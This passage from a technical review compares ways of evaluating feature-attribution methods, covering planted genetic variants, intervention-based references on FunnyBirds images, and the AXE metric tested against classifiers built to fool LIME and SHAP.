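where y is the person's standardised height and e is random noise. They then divided z into three ranges to get zero, one or two copies, with cut-offs that gave a realistic number of carriers. For the other types, they adjusted the procedure to produce the right pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.018 to 0.070, so even the strongest artificial variant accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in height.

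Reynolds and Pan measured recall separately for each type. The top 1% contained 5,530 variants, and a random ranking would place about 1% of the artificial ones there.

To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network with a decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling the variants among people, which keeps each variant's frequency but breaks its link to height. If useless real variants reach the top as often as decoys do, then

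precision at k = 1 − (decoys in the top k) / (real variants in the top k).

A random ranking would contain equal numbers of real variants and decoys and score about zero. The plain gradient's top 1% had a precision of 0.916, which corresponds to roughly 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys, so about 900 of the real variants were probably useless too.

Finally, they trained ten networks with different random starting points and measured how much each variant's score varied relative to its average. These are the results for the top 1%, with the variation in the last column:

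| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting | Precision | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| One-variant-at-a-time statistics | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | | |

The other two methods, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP, were within about 0.02 of integrated gradients on every measure. "Smoothed" scores are averaged over many copies of the input with random noise added, a technique called SmoothGrad. The last row is the standard linear analysis in genetics, which doesn't use the network.

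The plain gradient had the best combined score, at 0.66. The other methods scored about 0.53 without smoothing and 0.64 with it. The combined score weights recall, precision and stability equally, so someone who cares mostly about recessive variants would choose differently.

Reynolds and Pan think smoothing helped because it reduced noise in the gradients. There may be a simpler explanation for dominant variants. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between a person's genotype and a baseline, which here was the most common genotype. Only 10% to 14% of people carried the artificial dominant variants, so everyone else matched the baseline and scored exactly zero, which lowered the variants' average scores. Smoothing adds noise that makes the difference non-zero for almost everyone. If this explains the improvement, the unsmoothed method may have been right about each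 person and ranked these variants low because few people carry them.

The low recall for recessive and interacting variants is harder to interpret. Reynolds and Pan don't report checking that the network learned to use the artificial variants, and they didn't randomise height, so thousands of real variants could still predict it. The network may have ignored most of the recessive variants, in which case a faithful explanation should rank them low too. A permutation test on the 100 recessive variants could have checked this. Without that test, the recall of 0.24 reflects both how well the network learned the variants and how well the method explained the network. The comparison between methods is more reliable because they all explained the same network.

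Decoys avoid the main problem with literature lists, because a real variant that nobody has studied counts in the method's favour if it outranks the decoys. But they can't detect shortcuts. Some variants are more common in certain parts of Britain, and if people there are taller because of their diet, these variants will predict height without affecting it. Such a variant would beat its decoy and count as a success, as would a variant with no effect of its own that people usually inherit together with an important one. Precision here means only that the variants rank above noise, and Reynolds and Pan note that their artificial variants don't capture this kind of joint inheritance.

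### Measuring importance by intervention

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) build data from which they can cleanly remove a part j, then use the change in the model's output, g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j), as the reference score for that part. They don't try to force the model to use a particular feature. The score describes what the model does even if the model is inaccurate or uses a shortcut.

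They started from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Removing the wings reveals the background that was behind them, so there is no hole. The training images also include birds with missing parts, which means a bird without wings isn't a strange input for the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three kinds of data:

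- For black-and-white images, they turned the birds into silhouettes and dropped three of the 50 species because they differed from others only in colour.
- For time series, they followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance to its centre at each step. To remove a part, they deleted it from the image and traced the outline again.
- For tables, they used three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, and lowered one number by a single step.

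They scored explanations mainly by similarity, the sum of the smaller of e_j and g_j over all features, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | |
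| T-SHAP, windows | | 0.424 | |
| T-SHAP, regions | | 0.386 | |
| LORE | | | 0.784 |

RISE covers random parts of the input and averages the effects, T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE learns simple rules around one prediction. No method did well on all three kinds of data. LIME had the lowest similarity because it separated the bird from the background but didn't correctly divide the importance among the bird's parts. On a second measure for images, which tests whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, LIME scored highest, at 0.932, while the three gradient-based methods were close to the chance level of 0.5.

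The reference almost guarantees the plain gradient's high score of 0.980 for tables, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature and the reference lowers each number by only 0.01. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP instead compared each number with zero.

The difference is large even for the simple formula behind the table data. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

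0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2).

For x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the share of importance that each number gets is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 0.01 | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| Replace it with 0 | 65% | 23% | 12% |

The first number contributes most to the sum, but its curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change hardly affects the sum. Both rows are correct. The first row shows what would happen if the number were slightly lower, and the second shows what would happen if it were zero. The evaluator's choice of replacement value therefore partly determines which method scores best. The small step was chosen because it keeps the input realistic, but a bank customer who asks why a loan was refused may want to know about larger changes.

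Interventions on one part at a time also miss redundancy, so if either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the network to recognise a species, both get a reference score of zero.

### Scoring without a reference

All of these methods need either artificial data or an intervention. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both.

One objection to a fixed reference is that it gives every model the same target, as the radiologist's outline did for the opacity classifier and the marker classifier. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply this objection to groups of models that make nearly the same predictions. Explanations would be most useful for choosing a model in these cases, since accuracy can't separate the models.

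This is a convincing objection to human annotations, but it doesn't apply to every reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute their reference separately for each model and input, so it changes with the model. The papers also criticise tests that use a linear model's own coefficients as the reference, because coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same ranking as 0.5 and 0.3. This problem comes from scoring only ranks and signs, and a score that used the sizes would distinguish the two models.

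Their alternative, AXE, starts from the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. For each case, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the highest absolute scores.
2. Find the k other cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for this case from its outputs for the similar cases.

AXE is the share of cases in which this prediction is right. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, which is unrelated to x₁. If the explanation names x₁, nearly all the similar cases have the same answer, and AXE is close to 1. If it names x₂, the similar cases have a mix of answers, and AXE is about 0.5.

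Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP. These models base their decisions on a protected attribute such as race or gender, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so both methods attribute the decisions to a harmless decoy feature. The test compared explanations that named the protected attribute with explanations that named the decoy. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten comparisons, because they also query the model on artificial inputs and so have the same weakness as LIME and SHAP.

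### Redundancy and AXE

AXE is also unreliable when features are redundant. Suppose a lender's model decides only by ethnicity, and every applicant's postcode group matches their ethnicity. The most similar applicants by postcode are then also the most similar by ethnicity, so AXE gives a perfect score both to an explanation that names ethnicity and to one that names postcode, although the model never uses postcode. If postcode group matches ethnicity for only 95% of applicants, the ethnicity explanation scores 1.00 and the postcode explanation about 0.95. The deceptive models were easier to expose because their decoy features predicted the models' outputs much less well than postcode does in this example.

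The problem is general, because AXE is calculated only from the data, the model's outputs on those data and the explanation. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for two models with identical outputs on the data, even if one uses ethnicity and the other uses postcode. Rawal and colleagues write in the follow-up that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, but it can do so only when no other feature predicts the outputs equally well.

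Only an application that paired one group's ethnicity with the other group's postcode would separate the two lenders, and the data contain no such application. AXE deliberately avoids inputs of this kind because models can behave strangely on them, as the deceptive models do. An evaluator has to either accept the risk of unrealistic inputs or be unable to distinguish a feature from its copy.

AXE can also undervalue features that are informative only in combination. For the disease that occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, a correct explanation of a correct model scores about 0.5 with n = 1 but 1 with n = 2. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging the score over all values of n, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

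### From artificial data to real data

A method that passes a planted-feature test may still fail on real data. A watermark is compact and often the only thing that predicts the label, whereas the evidence for a disease may be spread over a whole lung, overlap with other evidence and differ between patients. The height study placed its artificial variants among real ones, but they still lacked the neighbouring variants that people normally inherit along with a real one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that results like theirs should complement, not replace, evaluations on real applications.

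Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a heatmap method misses a watermark that determines every label, we have little reason to trust it to find a subtler shortcut in the same kind of image. This conclusion applies only to similar models and data, since a method that fails on bird silhouettes may do better on tabular data.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on planted features before using it to explain the real model. A hospital worried about scanner markings could take its own X-rays, randomise the labels, add a realistic marking to one class and train the same type of network. It could then check whether its preferred method finds the marking, and repeat the test with fainter and more diffuse markings until the method fails. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using generative models to make the planted features look more natural, which would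 make the test harder and more like searching for a new signal.
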